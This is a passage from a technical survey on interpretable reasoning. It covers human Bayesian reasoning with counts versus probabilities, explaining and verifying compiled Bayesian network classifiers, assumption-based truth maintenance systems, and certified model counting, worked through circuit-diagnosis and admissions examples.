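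Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, gave 15 problems of this kind to 60 students in Salzburg who didn't know Bayes's rule. Each student saw every problem twice, a week apart, once with probabilities and once with counts. The problems also came in a standard version, which gave three pieces of information, as above, and a short version, which gave two, such as the share of women who test positive and the share who test positive and have cancer. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if it matched the exact value, apart from rounding, and the student's notes showed a valid method.

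Later experiments confirmed that counts help, but often found lower success rates. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), an early report of a meta-analysis, drew on 90 effects from 30 papers. The averages in the table below come from the published version of that meta-analysis, as *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reports them. The last two rows come from *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, an experiment that compared plain text with tree diagrams.

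| Source and version of the problem | Correct with probabilities | Correct with counts |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, three pieces of information | 16% | 46% |
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, two pieces | 28% | 50% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average | 4% | 24% |
| McDowell and Jacobs, average with visual aids | 26% | 47% |
| *Natural frequency trees*, text | 6% | 42% |
| *Natural frequency trees*, tree diagram | 22% | 60% |

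Counts also save time. In the experiment with trees, the median time for a correct answer was almost ten minutes with probabilities in plain text and just under three minutes with a tree of counts.

Even with counts, about three quarters of people on average fail to solve Bayesian reasoning problems. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many turn the counts back into probabilities and then get stuck in the harder calculation.

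### Why counts help

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage think counts help partly because they simplify the arithmetic to 8 ÷ (8 + 95). They also think the human mind evolved to handle counts, because our ancestors learned from events as they happened and never saw a percentage. Supporters of the "nested sets" account think counts help because they show which group is part of which. If so, anything else that makes the groups visible should help too.

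Both sides can explain a result from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage that seems to support evolved counting. In a second study, percentages of a group ("1% of women") produced no more correct solutions than probabilities for a single person (60 of 540 answers, against 66 of 540). Percentages restart from 100 for each group, which makes the arithmetic harder and hides how the groups fit together.

Experiments with training and diagrams distinguish the two accounts better. Fenwick and colleagues describe an experiment by Miroslav Sirota's group, in which students learned from diagrams with the numbers worded as either chances or counts. After training, between 64% and 74% of answers were correct, and the wording made no detectable difference. Fenwick and colleagues also report that Kunzelmann and colleagues gave advanced medical students diagrams that showed how every group and subgroup was related.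 With one type of diagram, the students solved 73% of the problems worded as probabilities and 80% of those worded as counts.

Neither result fits well with the idea that people need counts. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports that, among 342 college students, counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers, which is odd if the ability to reason with counts is inborn. Proponents of the evolutionary view reply that people who are good with numbers are better at turning a written problem into a form that suits the mind.

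The nested-sets account doesn't explain everything either. In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, people who could handle a pack of cards representing the problem did better whether it was stated in counts or probabilities, and the improvement was not simply due to the cards showing all the groups. The two sides have also moved closer together, with Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later saying that the relations between sets had been part of their account from the start.

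Practice also affects how well people read probabilities. In a training study by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, summarized by Fenwick and colleagues, students who learned Bayes's formula got about 60% of problems right afterwards but only about 20% five weeks later. Students who learned to draw up counts started at 75–90% and stayed high. But when good results were rewarded, the formula group kept its accuracy at about 70%, partly because some of them had revised at home. So someone who uses distributions every week may easily read one that confuses a newcomer.

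### The circuit as a million circuits

Counts give a distribution some of the readability of a set, because the reader can again think about cases. Picture a million circuits whose components each have a fault rate of 0.01. In 20,095 of them, the combination of faults is one that the two readings allow. Those circuits divide up as follows:

- A1 is faulty and M1 works in 9,900.
- M1 is faulty and A1 works in 9,900.
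- Both are faulty in 100.
- Neither is faulty in 195, and in all of these M2 is faulty together with A2, M3 or both.

This is a better summary than the five separate probabilities. It shows that A1 and M1 are equally suspect, that they rarely fail together, and that the fault is almost certainly in one of them.

Counts don't suit every question, though. In the experiments above, people had to find a conditional probability, such as the chance of cancer given a positive test. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* instead tested questions about two things being true at once, such as a woman having cancer and testing positive. According to Fenwick and colleagues, people answered these correctly more often with probabilities than with counts in three of the five displays. Those displays already showed the probability in question, while people given counts had to find two numbers and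 combine them.

The larger limitation is the size of the tree. Counts still help in somewhat bigger problems. When Hoffrage and colleagues gave medical students problems with three possible test results, three diseases, or two or three tests, counts raised the share of correct answers by 37 percentage points on average. But every additional yes/no test doubles the bottom row of the tree. With one disease and 20 tests, that row has 2²¹ counts, or about 2.1 million, so the tree has too many cases to read, just as the full possibility set did. Nobody could draw the tree for QMR-DT's 4,000 findings.

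### Experiments with rules and networks

None of the experiments so far asked the same questions of two groups, one given a possibility set and the other a distribution over the same worlds. The card problems test sets and the cancer problems test probabilities, and their tasks and scoring differ, so the 63% in one can't be compared with the 24% in the other. A later section covers experiments in which people see a short list of a classifier's likely answers. The nearest evidence about larger records comes from studies of how people read rules, which resemble constraints, and from a few studies of Bayesian networks.

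*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviewed 273 studies that use symbols such as rules or logic to explain or constrain neural networks. Rule sets and decision trees were the most common form of explanation, but few of the studies tested them on people.

In existing tests, larger rules take longer to read. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) reviews several of these tests. Huysmans and colleagues found that people spend longer on more complex tasks, and Lage and colleagues found that rule size and repeated terms can affect speed, accuracy and confidence. In *RuleMatrix* (2018), participants used a list of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions, to answer questions about a neural network that predicted diabetes. They took nearly 15 minutes on average for 12 tasks and were right most of the time, but slowed down when they had to compare several rules. One participant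 had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must be true at the same time.

How the rules depend on one another also affects how easy they are to read. In an ordered list, "else if" means that a rule applies only if every earlier rule has failed, so a reader can't understand the tenth rule without the previous nine. Each rule in an unordered set can be read on its own. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) describes a test in which 70 undergraduates used different rule models to make predictions by hand. They were least accurate with the ordered list and most accurate with two of the unordered sets. One of those two came from a new method that favors small models, and the students took less than half as long with it as with two other unordered models. But the models also differed in size and wording, and the researchers were testing their own method against its competitors. In a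 study that *Visualizing Rule Sets* also covers, Lakkaraju and colleagues likewise found that people read unordered sets faster and more accurately than ordered lists.

Researchers do not agree on the best layout, which probably depends on the question. *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites one comparison in which trees worked better than tables for following an investment strategy, and another in which structured text beat both when people had to find the conditions that matched a case.

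There is even less evidence about how well people understand Bayesian networks. Each number in a network's tables has a stated meaning, and *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) notes that this apparent transparency is part of the networks' appeal in medicine. But the paper also notes that people don't reason the way a network computes, and that very little is known about how well they understand the explanations researchers have proposed. It describes ongoing work in which people interpreted four kinds of explanation.

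*Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) identifies only one earlier study devoted to testing such explanations on people. Its own test had 25 participants, all from computer science and engineering, and only two of them were experienced with Bayesian networks. They read explanations of three kinds of reasoning: from causes to effects, from effects to causes, and between competing causes, as when a fault in A1 makes a fault in M1 less likely. They scored each explanation and chose the one that helped them most. Such scores measure whether people feel they understand, and the students in the card experiment felt just as sure when they were wrong as when they were right.

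## Turning a probabilistic classifier into a logical one

People who use a Bayesian network often need only a decision from it, such as whether to admit a student or approve a loan. A network used this way is a classifier, which takes some features of a case and outputs "yes" if the probability of a chosen outcome reaches a threshold. The same features always produce the same output, so the classifier defines a yes/no function that can be described without mentioning probabilities.

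*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) showed how to turn this function into a decision diagram for naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features as independent of one another once the outcome is known. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) used such diagrams to explain individual decisions. The diagram represents the set of inputs that get a "yes", much as the circuit's diagram represented its 27 surviving worlds.

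### An admissions classifier

Shih and colleagues use the example of a classifier that decides whether a university admits a student, based on four yes/no features. Each applicant starts with a 0.30 probability of admission, and the classifier admits anyone whose probability is at least 0.50 after the features are taken into account.

| Feature | Probability if admitted | Probability if rejected | Odds multiply by, if present | Odds multiply by, if absent |
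|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: has work experience | 0.96 | 0.10 | 9.6 | 0.044 |
| F: is a first-time applicant | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 0.375 |
| E: passed the entrance exam | 0.40 | 0.15 | 2.67 | 0.706 |
| G: has the expected grades | 0.97 | 0.11 | 8.82 | 0.034 |

Consider an applicant with W, F and E but poor grades. The classifier compares two products:

- admitted: 0.30 × 0.96 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.002419
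- rejected: 0.70 × 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.89 = 0.001869

The probability of admission is 0.002419 ÷ (0.002419 + 0.001869) = 0.5642, so the answer is "yes".

The last two columns show a shorter way to calculate the same answer. The odds start at 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.429, and each feature multiplies them by its factor. For this applicant, they end at 1.29. A probability of 0.50 means odds of 1, so the classifier admits anyone whose final odds are 1 or more.

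### Expanding and merging

To build the diagram, a program takes the features in a fixed order, here W, F, E, G.

1. It starts with a single node that holds the starting odds.
2. It expands every node in the bottom row by adding a branch for each value of the next feature, and multiplies the odds by the matching factor.
3. It merges any two nodes in the new row that would lead to the same decisions however the remaining features turn out.
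4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no features are left, then sends every path with odds of at least 1 to "yes" and the others to "no".

The merging is easiest to see just before the last feature, grades. Good grades multiply the odds by 8.82 and poor grades by 0.034. An applicant whose odds are 29.7 or higher is therefore admitted whatever their grades, and one whose odds are below 0.113 is rejected. Applicants between those limits are admitted only if their grades are good.

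W, F and E have eight combinations. The applicant with all three has odds of 38.4 and is certain to get in. Four combinations, with odds from 0.18 to 10.2, fall in the middle range, so the program merges them into one node that tests G. The remaining three are certain to fail. After the program also drops tests whose two branches lead to the same place, six tests remain:

1. Work experience? If yes, go to 2. If no, go to 3.
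2. First-time applicant? If yes, go to 4. If no, go to 6.
3. First-time applicant? If yes, go to 5. If no, reject.
4. Passed the exam? If yes, admit. If no, go to 6.
5. Passed the exam? If yes, go to 6. If no, reject.
6. Expected grades? If yes, admit. If no, reject.

Chan and Darwiche found a way to spot matching nodes without trying every combination of the remaining features. Their program finishes one branch first and works out, from the bottom up, the range of odds for which each node in it would give the same decisions. When a later path reaches the same row with odds inside a node's range, the program connects the path to that node.

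This also limits the size of the diagram. After k yes/no features, a row has at most 2ᵏ nodes. If m features remain, there are 2ᵐ ways to complete the input. As the odds rise, these completions switch from "no" to "yes" one after another and never switch back, so the row needs at most 2ᵐ + 1 different nodes. The first limit is tighter near the top of the diagram and the second is tighter near the bottom, so the total size is at most of order 2 to the power n/2 for n features. For 50 features, the diagram needs at most about 100 million nodes, compared with 10¹⁵ possible inputs.

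Real classifiers often need far fewer nodes. Chan and Darwiche compiled a classifier that sorts mushrooms by 22 features, many with more than two values. It has about 10¹⁴ possible inputs, but their smallest diagram for it had 43,638 nodes.

The limit is still exponential, and Shih and colleagues proved that compiling a naive Bayes classifier is NP-hard. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. The classifier has one feature per number, and it adds the number to a score if the feature is true and subtracts it if false. It answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Flipping every feature reverses the sign of the score, so exactly half the inputs get a "yes" unless some score is zero, which happens only if an equal split exists. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, 1 + 2 = 3, so only three of the eight inputs get a "yes". Those inputs can be counted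 quickly with a decision diagram, so a fast way to compile the diagram would also give a fast way to solve the splitting problem, which is NP-complete.

### Reasons for a single decision

A sufficient reason is a minimal set of input facts that determines the decision regardless of the other inputs. Shih and colleagues call it a prime-implicant explanation.

Take the applicant who has all four features and a probability of 0.9971. In this classifier, having a feature always raises the odds. To test whether some of her features are enough, we can therefore assume that she lacks all the others. An applicant with only work experience and good grades has a probability of 0.9057, so that pair is sufficient. No other pair is, since the next best, F and G, gives only 0.2933. No single feature can be enough either, because each belongs to a pair that fails. Two of the four possible triples contain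 W and G and so aren't minimal. The other two both pass, which gives three sufficient reasons:

- work experience and good grades (0.9057)
- work experience, first application and a passed exam (0.5642)
- first application, a passed exam and good grades (0.6105)

These three reasons also describe the whole classifier, which admits an applicant exactly when at least one of them holds.

An applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but she failed the exam and has poor grades. Her probability is 0.2552, and the classifier rejects her. The failed exam and poor grades are together sufficient for rejection, because her other two features are already as favorable as they can be. Neither is sufficient alone, since passing the exam would raise her probability to 0.5642 and good grades would raise it to 0.9890. The pair is the only sufficient reason for her rejection, and she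 can learn from it that either improvement would have got her in.

Shih and colleagues also define the minimum-cardinality explanation. For an admitted applicant, it keeps as few positive features as possible and switches the rest to negative without changing the decision. The applicant with all four features has only one such explanation, work experience and good grades. The two reasons with three features don't count because they are longer. For a rejected applicant, the explanation keeps as few negative features as possible.

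In this classifier, extra positive features can never turn a "yes" into a "no", so the minimum-cardinality explanations are the same as the shortest sufficient reasons. In classifiers without this property, the two can differ widely.

### Sixteen votes in Congress

Shih and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier to predict the party of US House members from 16 votes. It was right 91.0% of the time. The compiled diagram uses 630 nodes to represent the classifier's decisions on all 65,536 possible voting records.

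One Republican, correctly classified, had voted "yes" on seven of the issues. A minimum-cardinality explanation keeps three of those votes, those on freezing physicians' fees, aid to El Salvador, and crime. If he had reversed his other four "yes" votes, the classifier would still have labeled him a Republican.

This doesn't mean that the three votes settle the matter, because the explanation assumes that all his other votes are "no". The decision has 30 sufficient reasons, and the two shortest contain nine votes each. One of them consists of these votes:

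- "yes" on the physicians' fee freeze, aid to El Salvador, the right to sue under the Superfund pollution law, and crime
- "no" on the budget resolution, a ban on anti-satellite tests, aid to the Nicaraguan Contras, the MX missile, and duty-free exports

With those nine votes fixed, the classifier outputs "Republican" for all 128 combinations of the other seven. There are 506 sufficient reasons across all the decisions the classifier can make.

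| Votes in the reason | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 35 | 308 | 143 | 19 | 1 |

Most people probably couldn't use these reasons as explanations. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) suggests that more than nine features are probably too many for a human reader. It cites George Miller's 1956 paper on the limits of human information processing, which is weak support for a rule about explanations. By that rule, 471 of the 506 reasons are too long. It is also unclear which of the 30 to show. Each is correct, but someone who reads only one may conclude that the seven votes it leaves out are irrelevant, even though other reasons for the same decision may include them. Shih and colleagues didn't test the explanations on readers.

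A sufficient reason is more useful to someone who wants to dispute or check a decision. With a naive Bayes classifier, they can multiply the odds by the factors for the nine votes, give each of the other seven votes the value that counts most against "Republican", and see if the result still reaches the threshold. This takes a few minutes with a calculator and doesn't require the diagram. But it only confirms what the classifier does, not that the decision is correct. The 9% of members the classifier puts in the wrong party have equally valid sufficient reasons.

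### What the threshold discards

The applicant with a probability of 0.5642 and the one with 0.9971 both get a "yes", so a university with one place left couldn't use the diagram to choose between them.

Readers also can't recover the original probabilities from the diagram. If we change the starting probability of admission from 0.30 to anything between 0.25 and 0.50, all 16 decisions stay the same. At 0.50, the weaker applicant's probability is 0.75 instead of 0.56, but the diagram is identical. With the starting probability at 0.30, raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 would reject her, and the university would need to compile a new diagram.

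Chan and Darwiche treat this insensitivity as useful information. In their example, a classifier confirms a pregnancy if three tests together make it at least 90% probable. Suppose a better urine test misses 10% of pregnancies instead of 27%, and gives false alarms in 5% of cases instead of 10.7%. They show that the classifier would still give the same answer for every set of results. A clinic could therefore switch to the better test and keep its decision rule, and its decisions would be right more often because the test results would be more accurate.

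### Larger networks and more than two answers

Shih and colleagues extended the method to tree-shaped networks with hidden variables, where the limit on size is of order 2^(3n/4). *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Zhang and Darwiche, 2026) handles Bayesian networks of any shape and classifiers with more than two answers. Its program fixes the features in groups and tries to stop early. The unfixed features can affect the answer only through certain hidden variables. If one answer is already behind another in every state of those variables, the remaining features can't put it ahead, so the program doesn't need to go through them.

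The new program solved 492 of 554 test problems within a limit of four hours each, compared with 166 for the best earlier program. One harder problem, with 22 yes/no features and about 4.2 million possible inputs, had taken the earlier program almost seven hours. The new program solved it in 30 seconds and produced a circuit of 2,453 nodes.

Zhang and Darwiche also show how to give better reasons when features have more than two values. In their example, a patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive CT scan is diagnosed with disease type 2. One sufficient reason is that the blood pressure is high and the heart rate is normal. This is narrower than necessary, because the diagnosis would be the same whenever the blood pressure isn't normal and the heart rate isn't low. A doctor can learn more from the broader reason about what affects the classifier's decision.

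### Checking rules for every input

People can also use a compiled classifier to test general claims about its behavior. Stepka, Gisolfi and Dubrawski (2024), in *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks*, translate the diagram into a list of constraints and pass it to a satisfiability program. To check a rule such as "applicants who meet these conditions get the loan", they have the program search for an applicant who meets the conditions and doesn't get it. If no such applicant exists, the rule holds for every possible input. Otherwise, the program returns a counterexample.

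They can also check that raising a value, such as a person's assets, never changes the decision more than once. To do this, they join three copies of the classifier, give them increasing values of assets, and test whether the answers can go "yes, no, yes" or "no, yes, no".

Compilation took nearly five minutes for a network with 76 variables, and each later check took a few seconds on average. In a trial with loan data, Stepka and colleagues trained ten networks and tested them against eleven rules they had written for creditworthiness. Five of the networks broke every rule. The best one satisfied seven and had an accuracy of 72.3%, while one that satisfied none had an accuracy of 72.4%, so ordinary accuracy testing would not have distinguished them. The network that satisfied seven rules failed the check on assets for a customer with high net worth and no debt. An expert still has to examine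 such counterexamples to judge whether the network or the rule is at fault.

### Shorter reasons with a weaker guarantee

*On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defends strict guarantees by pointing to popular methods that treat the classifier as a black box, which can explain a refused loan in a way that also fits applicants whose loans the bank approved. But the paper also describes length as arguably the most visible drawback of sufficient reasons, and it studies a compromise. The decision no longer has to stay the same for every value of the other features, only with a probability of at least δ, where δ = 1 gives the original definition.

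Subercaseaux and colleagues show how much shorter the reasons can become. In their example, an input has 1,000 yes/no features, all true. The first adds 1,000 points, each of the others adds one, and the classifier outputs "yes" at 1,250 points or more. A strict sufficient reason needs 251 features: the first one and any 250 others. But if the others are set by coin tosses, about 500 of them will be true, so the first feature alone leads to "yes" with a probability above 0.999999.

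Unlike the strict guarantee, the weaker one depends on how likely the other features are. Suppose we give "work experience" alone as the reason the admissions classifier admits someone. The decision is "yes" for five of the eight combinations of the other three features, so if all eight are equally likely, the probability of "yes" is 0.625. If we use the classifier's own probabilities for applicants with work experience, it is 0.81. So a short explanation needs a distribution again, and someone checking it has to ask where that distribution came from.

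Subercaseaux and colleagues give the example of a rejected bank customer who receives a short explanation with δ = 0.95 and understands it to mean that 95% of applicants with that profile are also rejected. But their efficient method treats every feature outside the explanation as an independent, fair coin toss. Real applicants' features tend to be correlated, since people with low incomes often have few assets too, so the true figure could be well above or below 95%. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient method exists even for independent features with different probabilities.

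Finding the shortest such reason is also hard in general. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can even come close to the shortest length for decision trees, which many people consider easy to read. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes a partial workaround, citing a 2021 result about approximating a classifier with a shallow decision tree. If the tree rarely disagrees with the classifier, the few features tested on an input's path through the tree usually give a good probabilistic reason for that input.

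Classifiers that add up points are easier. The naive Bayes classifiers above are of this kind, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Subercaseaux and colleagues rank the features by how much each one helps the decision, add them in that order, and estimate the probability by sampling. The method is fast in theory if the user accepts a δ slightly different from the one requested. They say that in practice 500 features already take a lot of computation with a tolerance of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure. They also prove that a slightly higher δ can require a much longer explanation, so a user who asks for a little more certainty may get a list too long to read.

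*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) also defines global versions of these reasons, which describe the classifier's decisions in general. They average, over all inputs, the probability that fixing certain features preserves the decision. If the 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, fixing work experience and grades preserves the decision with an average probability of 13/16, while fixing first-time status and the exam result preserves it with 10/16. These averages summarize which features matter to the university, but they don't guarantee that fixing those features preserves the decision for a particular applicant.

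## Tracing and checking a conclusion

A sufficient reason shows which facts fix a classifier's decision, but it doesn't show where the classifier's probabilities came from or whether the program that compiled it made a mistake. An audit has to check both what a conclusion depends on and whether the program computed it correctly. A program can record all its assumptions and still get a sum wrong, or calculate correctly from an invented fault rate. The fourth premise of the usual argument, that conclusions drawn from sets are easier to audit, could therefore hold for only one of these tasks.

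### Recording what a conclusion depends on

An assumption-based truth maintenance system keeps track of which assumptions support each conclusion. The version that de Kleer introduced in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) works alongside a problem solver, the program that makes the actual inferences. It keeps four kinds of record:

- An assumption is something the system has decided to suppose, here that a particular component works.
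- A justification records one inference, such as "M2 works, so Y = 6".
- A label lists the minimal sets of assumptions under which a statement holds.
- A conflict is a set of assumptions that can't all be true.

In this section, each set in a label lists components that are assumed to work, as a conflict does. The label {A2, M3} therefore means "if A2 and M3 both work".

When the problem solver reports a new justification, the system updates the label of its conclusion in three steps:

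1. It takes one set from the label of each statement the inference used and merges them into one set. It does this for every combination.
2. It removes any result that contains a known conflict.
3. It removes any result that contains another set in the label.

If the label has changed, the system repeats these steps for everything that depends on it.

For example, M2's rule gives Y = 6 with the label {M2}. If M3 works, then Z = 6, and if A2 works too, Y must again be 12 − 6 = 6, because G was 12. So the full label of Y = 6 is {M2}, {A2, M3}. If M1 and A1 both work, the reading of F instead gives Y = 4. The same method gives the remaining labels.

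| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| X = 6 | {M1} |
| X = 4 | {A1, M2}, {A1, A2, M3} |
| Y = 6 | {M2}, {A2, M3} |
| Y = 4 | {A1, M1} |
| Z = 6 | {M3}, {A2, M2} |
| Z = 8 | {A1, A2, M1} |

Y can't be both 6 and 4, so the system merges each set in one label with each set in the other. {M2} and {A1, M1} give the conflict {A1, M1, M2}, while {A2, M3} and {A1, M1} give {A1, A2, M1, M3}. These two conflicts reduced the 32 worlds to 27.

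De Kleer requires every label to be consistent (no set contains a conflict), sound (the statement follows from each set), complete (every consistent set of assumptions that implies the statement contains one of the sets listed) and minimal (no set listed contains another). Completeness is especially useful in an audit because it ensures that the label leaves out no independent line of support. An auditor who distrusts M2 can see that Y = 6 also follows without it. To check the individual steps, the auditor can follow the justifications back from the conclusion.

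### Withdrawing an assumption

If the engineer stops assuming that M2 works, Y = 6 still follows from A2 and M3. If she also stops assuming that M3 works, it no longer follows. The system can determine both results without making any new inferences, because it only checks whether the remaining assumptions include one of the sets in the label.

Jon Doyle's earlier truth maintenance system marked each statement as believed or not believed under one consistent set of assumptions at a time. De Kleer points out that this made it hard to compare two solutions or return to a previous one. De Kleer's system can hold Y = 6 and Y = 4 at the same time because each has its own label.

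So far, the readings have been premises, which the system always accepts as true and leaves out of labels. De Kleer recommends attaching an extra assumption to any inference that someone may later want to withdraw. If f stands for "the reading of F is correct" and g for "the reading of G is correct", the label of Y = 6 is {M2}, {A2, M3, g}, and the conflicts are {A1, M1, M2, f} and {A1, A2, M1, M3, f, g}.

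If the meter at G turns out to be broken, the system records {g} as a conflict and removes every other set that contains g. The label of Y = 6 shrinks to {M2}, and only the first of the two original conflicts remains. The reading of G had ruled out the world in which only M2 is faulty, and that world is now possible again.

The system also loses less information when readings contradict each other. If the engineer measures F as 10 and then as 11, the system records that the two readings can't both be correct and keeps the conclusions that depend on only one of them. The plain possibility set became empty in this case.

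The designer has to add these extra assumptions in advance. De Kleer's system can also delete a justification directly, but he calls this very inefficient. If the deleted justification had produced a conflict, the system would have to restore any larger conflicts it had discarded as redundant, and every label might change.

### When labels grow too long

Labels can become much larger than the problem they describe. The plant with 20 pumps, each with a backup, runs as long as at least one pump in every pair works. We can write this as 41 justifications, two for each pair and one for the whole plant. But the label of "the plant runs" has to list every way of choosing one working pump from each pair. That is 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of 20 assumptions each. The decision diagram for the same plant had 42 vertices.

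De Kleer knew of the risk but considered it small in practice. He argued that it isn't easy to construct a problem that forces the system to consider every combination of assumptions, and that the design was practical even with 1,000 assumptions. The plant example is consistent with his argument, since 40 assumptions have 2⁴⁰ combinations and the label lists only 2²⁰ of them, but that is still about a million sets, too many for a person to read.

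In *The Computational Complexity of Assumption-Based Truth Maintenance Systems*, Provan (1988) proved that computing labels has exponential complexity in the number of assumptions for almost all Boolean expressions, even though a program can find one satisfying world in linear time. He concluded that even moderately large problems would be infeasible without restructuring. A great many of these expressions have no pattern, so labels for an engineered machine may be easier to compute than this result suggests, but the plant shows that a regular design doesn't guarantee short labels.

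*CATMS* (DeCoste and Collins, 1991) compresses labels by treating intermediate conclusions as assumptions. For the plant, we could treat "pair 1 runs", "pair 2 runs" and so on as assumptions. The label of "the plant runs" then contains a single set with 20 members. To find out whether the 20 main pumps are enough, the program first adds every assumption that follows from them, including the 20 statements about pairs. It then checks whether the expanded set includes the set in the label.

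This moves some of the work from building labels to answering questions. DeCoste and Collins report that this is usually worthwhile, and the shorter label is also easier to read. But an auditor who wants to know which pumps the conclusion depends on now has to look up the justifications for each pair.

A program can also compute only part of the label. If every assumption has a weight, such as −log of its probability, the program can look for the sets with the lowest total weight first and stop after finding a few, much as Sherlock did with diagnoses. For the plant, finding the set with the lowest total weight takes one comparison per pair. But if no set in a partial label fits the current assumptions, the conclusion might still follow from a set the program never computed.

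### What a probability rests on

A list of inputs is less informative for a probability, because M2's figure of 0.0196 depends on every number and assumption in the model. It is more useful to know how much the figure would change if one of them were wrong, which sensitivity analysis measures by changing one input at a time. In the table, one component has a fault rate of 0.02 while the others stay at 0.01.

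| Fault rate doubled | A1 is faulty | M1 is faulty | M2 is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.020 |
| A1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.016 |
| M1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.016 |
| M2 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.039 |
| A2 or M3 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.024 |

The choice between A1 and M1 depends entirely on their fault rates, because the ratio of their probabilities equals the ratio of those rates. A tiny difference in reliability would settle which to replace first. The conclusion that M2 is an unlikely culprit is much more robust. If m is M2's fault rate and the other rates stay at 0.01,

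P(M2 is faulty) = 1.98m ÷ (1 + 0.98m)

M2 becomes a stronger suspect than A1 only if m is above about 0.25, 25 times the assumed rate. For larger systems, the two passes through a compiled circuit compute how fast the result changes with each rate.

However, this kind of analysis covers only the numbers in the model. Adding the power surge from the earlier network roughly doubles M2's probability, from 0.0196 to 0.041. Changing the five fault rates one at a time wouldn't have revealed this, because none of them represents a common cause.

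An auditor may also want to know how much each piece of evidence contributed. In the admissions classifier this has a clear answer, since work experience multiplies the odds by 9.6 whatever the applicant's other features. In the circuit, it depends on the order of the readings:

- If F = 10 comes first, it raises M2's probability from 0.01 to 0.337, and G = 12 then lowers it to 0.0196.
- If G = 12 comes first, it rules out no worlds and changes nothing. F = 10 then raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.0196.

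So the reading of F adds either 0.327 or 0.0096, depending on the order, and the average of the two is not its effect in either order. De Kleer notes that labels, by contrast, are the same whatever order the system receives its assumptions and justifications in.

Neither analysis shows where the fault rates came from, so the designer has to record that separately. A rate of 0.01 might be an engineer's guess, or it might come from a test in which 2 of 200 multipliers failed. That test result is also compatible with a true rate of 0.03, and if that were M2's rate, the probability that M2 is faulty would be 0.058. A truth maintenance system could attach an assumption to each rate, such as "the tested batch was typical". If that assumption later fails, the system can list every figure that needs recalculating.

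### Checking a result without trusting the program

The fourth premise is mostly right about tracing what a conclusion rests on, at least while labels stay short. How hard it is to check that the program computed the conclusion correctly depends more on the kind of claim than on the choice between sets and probabilities.

| Claim | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| A2 and M2 could be the only faulty parts. | One world, to test against each constraint |
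| If only one part is faulty, it must be A1 or M1. | A refutation of the opposite, to check step by step |
| M2 is faulty with probability 0.0196. | A proof that the program included exactly the right worlds, and an exact sum |

To establish the second claim, a refutation supposes that it is false and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose A1 and M1 both work.
2. Because of the first conflict, M2 must be faulty.
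3. Only one part is faulty, so A2 and M3 work.
4. A1, A2, M1 and M3 then all work, which the second conflict rules out.

The certificate lists which constraints to use and in what order, so the checker doesn't have to search. A longer refutation proves intermediate statements this way, possibly a huge number of them, and later steps can use the earlier ones.

*Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) reports that all modern satisfiability programs can produce such refutations with little loss of speed. The same asymmetry applies to the rules that Stepka and colleagues tested on loan classifiers. Anyone can check a counterexample to a rule by running the classifier on that one applicant, but confirming that a rule holds for every applicant requires a refutation, unless one trusts the satisfiability program.

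### Certifying a count

Counting is harder to certify because including one world too many or too few makes the answer wrong. The method of Bryant and colleagues starts from a compiled circuit like the d-DNNF for the 27 worlds:

A1 or (not A1 and M1) or (not A1 and not M1 and M2 and (A2 or (not A2 and M3)))

Here A1 again means "A1 is faulty". The compiler could make at least three kinds of mistake, and the certificate has to rule out each of them.

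| Mistake in the circuit | Resulting count | What the certificate must prove |
|---|---|---|
| It leaves out the branch "not A1 and M1". | 19 | Every world allowed by the constraints is in the circuit. |
| It ignores the second conflict. | 28 | Every world in the circuit meets the constraints. |
| It has "M1" in place of "not A1 and M1", so that two branches overlap. | 35 | The branches of every OR exclude each other. |

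The certificate must also show that the branches of every AND share no variables. The checker can then compute the count from the circuit. Proving that no worlds are missing is usually the hardest part, because it requires a refutation.

Certificates in an earlier method by Capelli, Lagniez and Marquis could fail to prove what they were supposed to, because the method used a standard refutation checker. Such a checker allows any step that doesn't make a satisfiable list of constraints unsatisfiable. That is enough for refutations, but the step can still remove some solutions. For example, with three variables, "x or z" has six solutions. The checker would accept adding "y or not z", which leaves only four. Bryant and colleagues confirmed that a faulty or malicious compiler could exploit this to get a wrong result accepted. They found a similar weakness in their own rules when they tried to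 prove the rules sound in Lean, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

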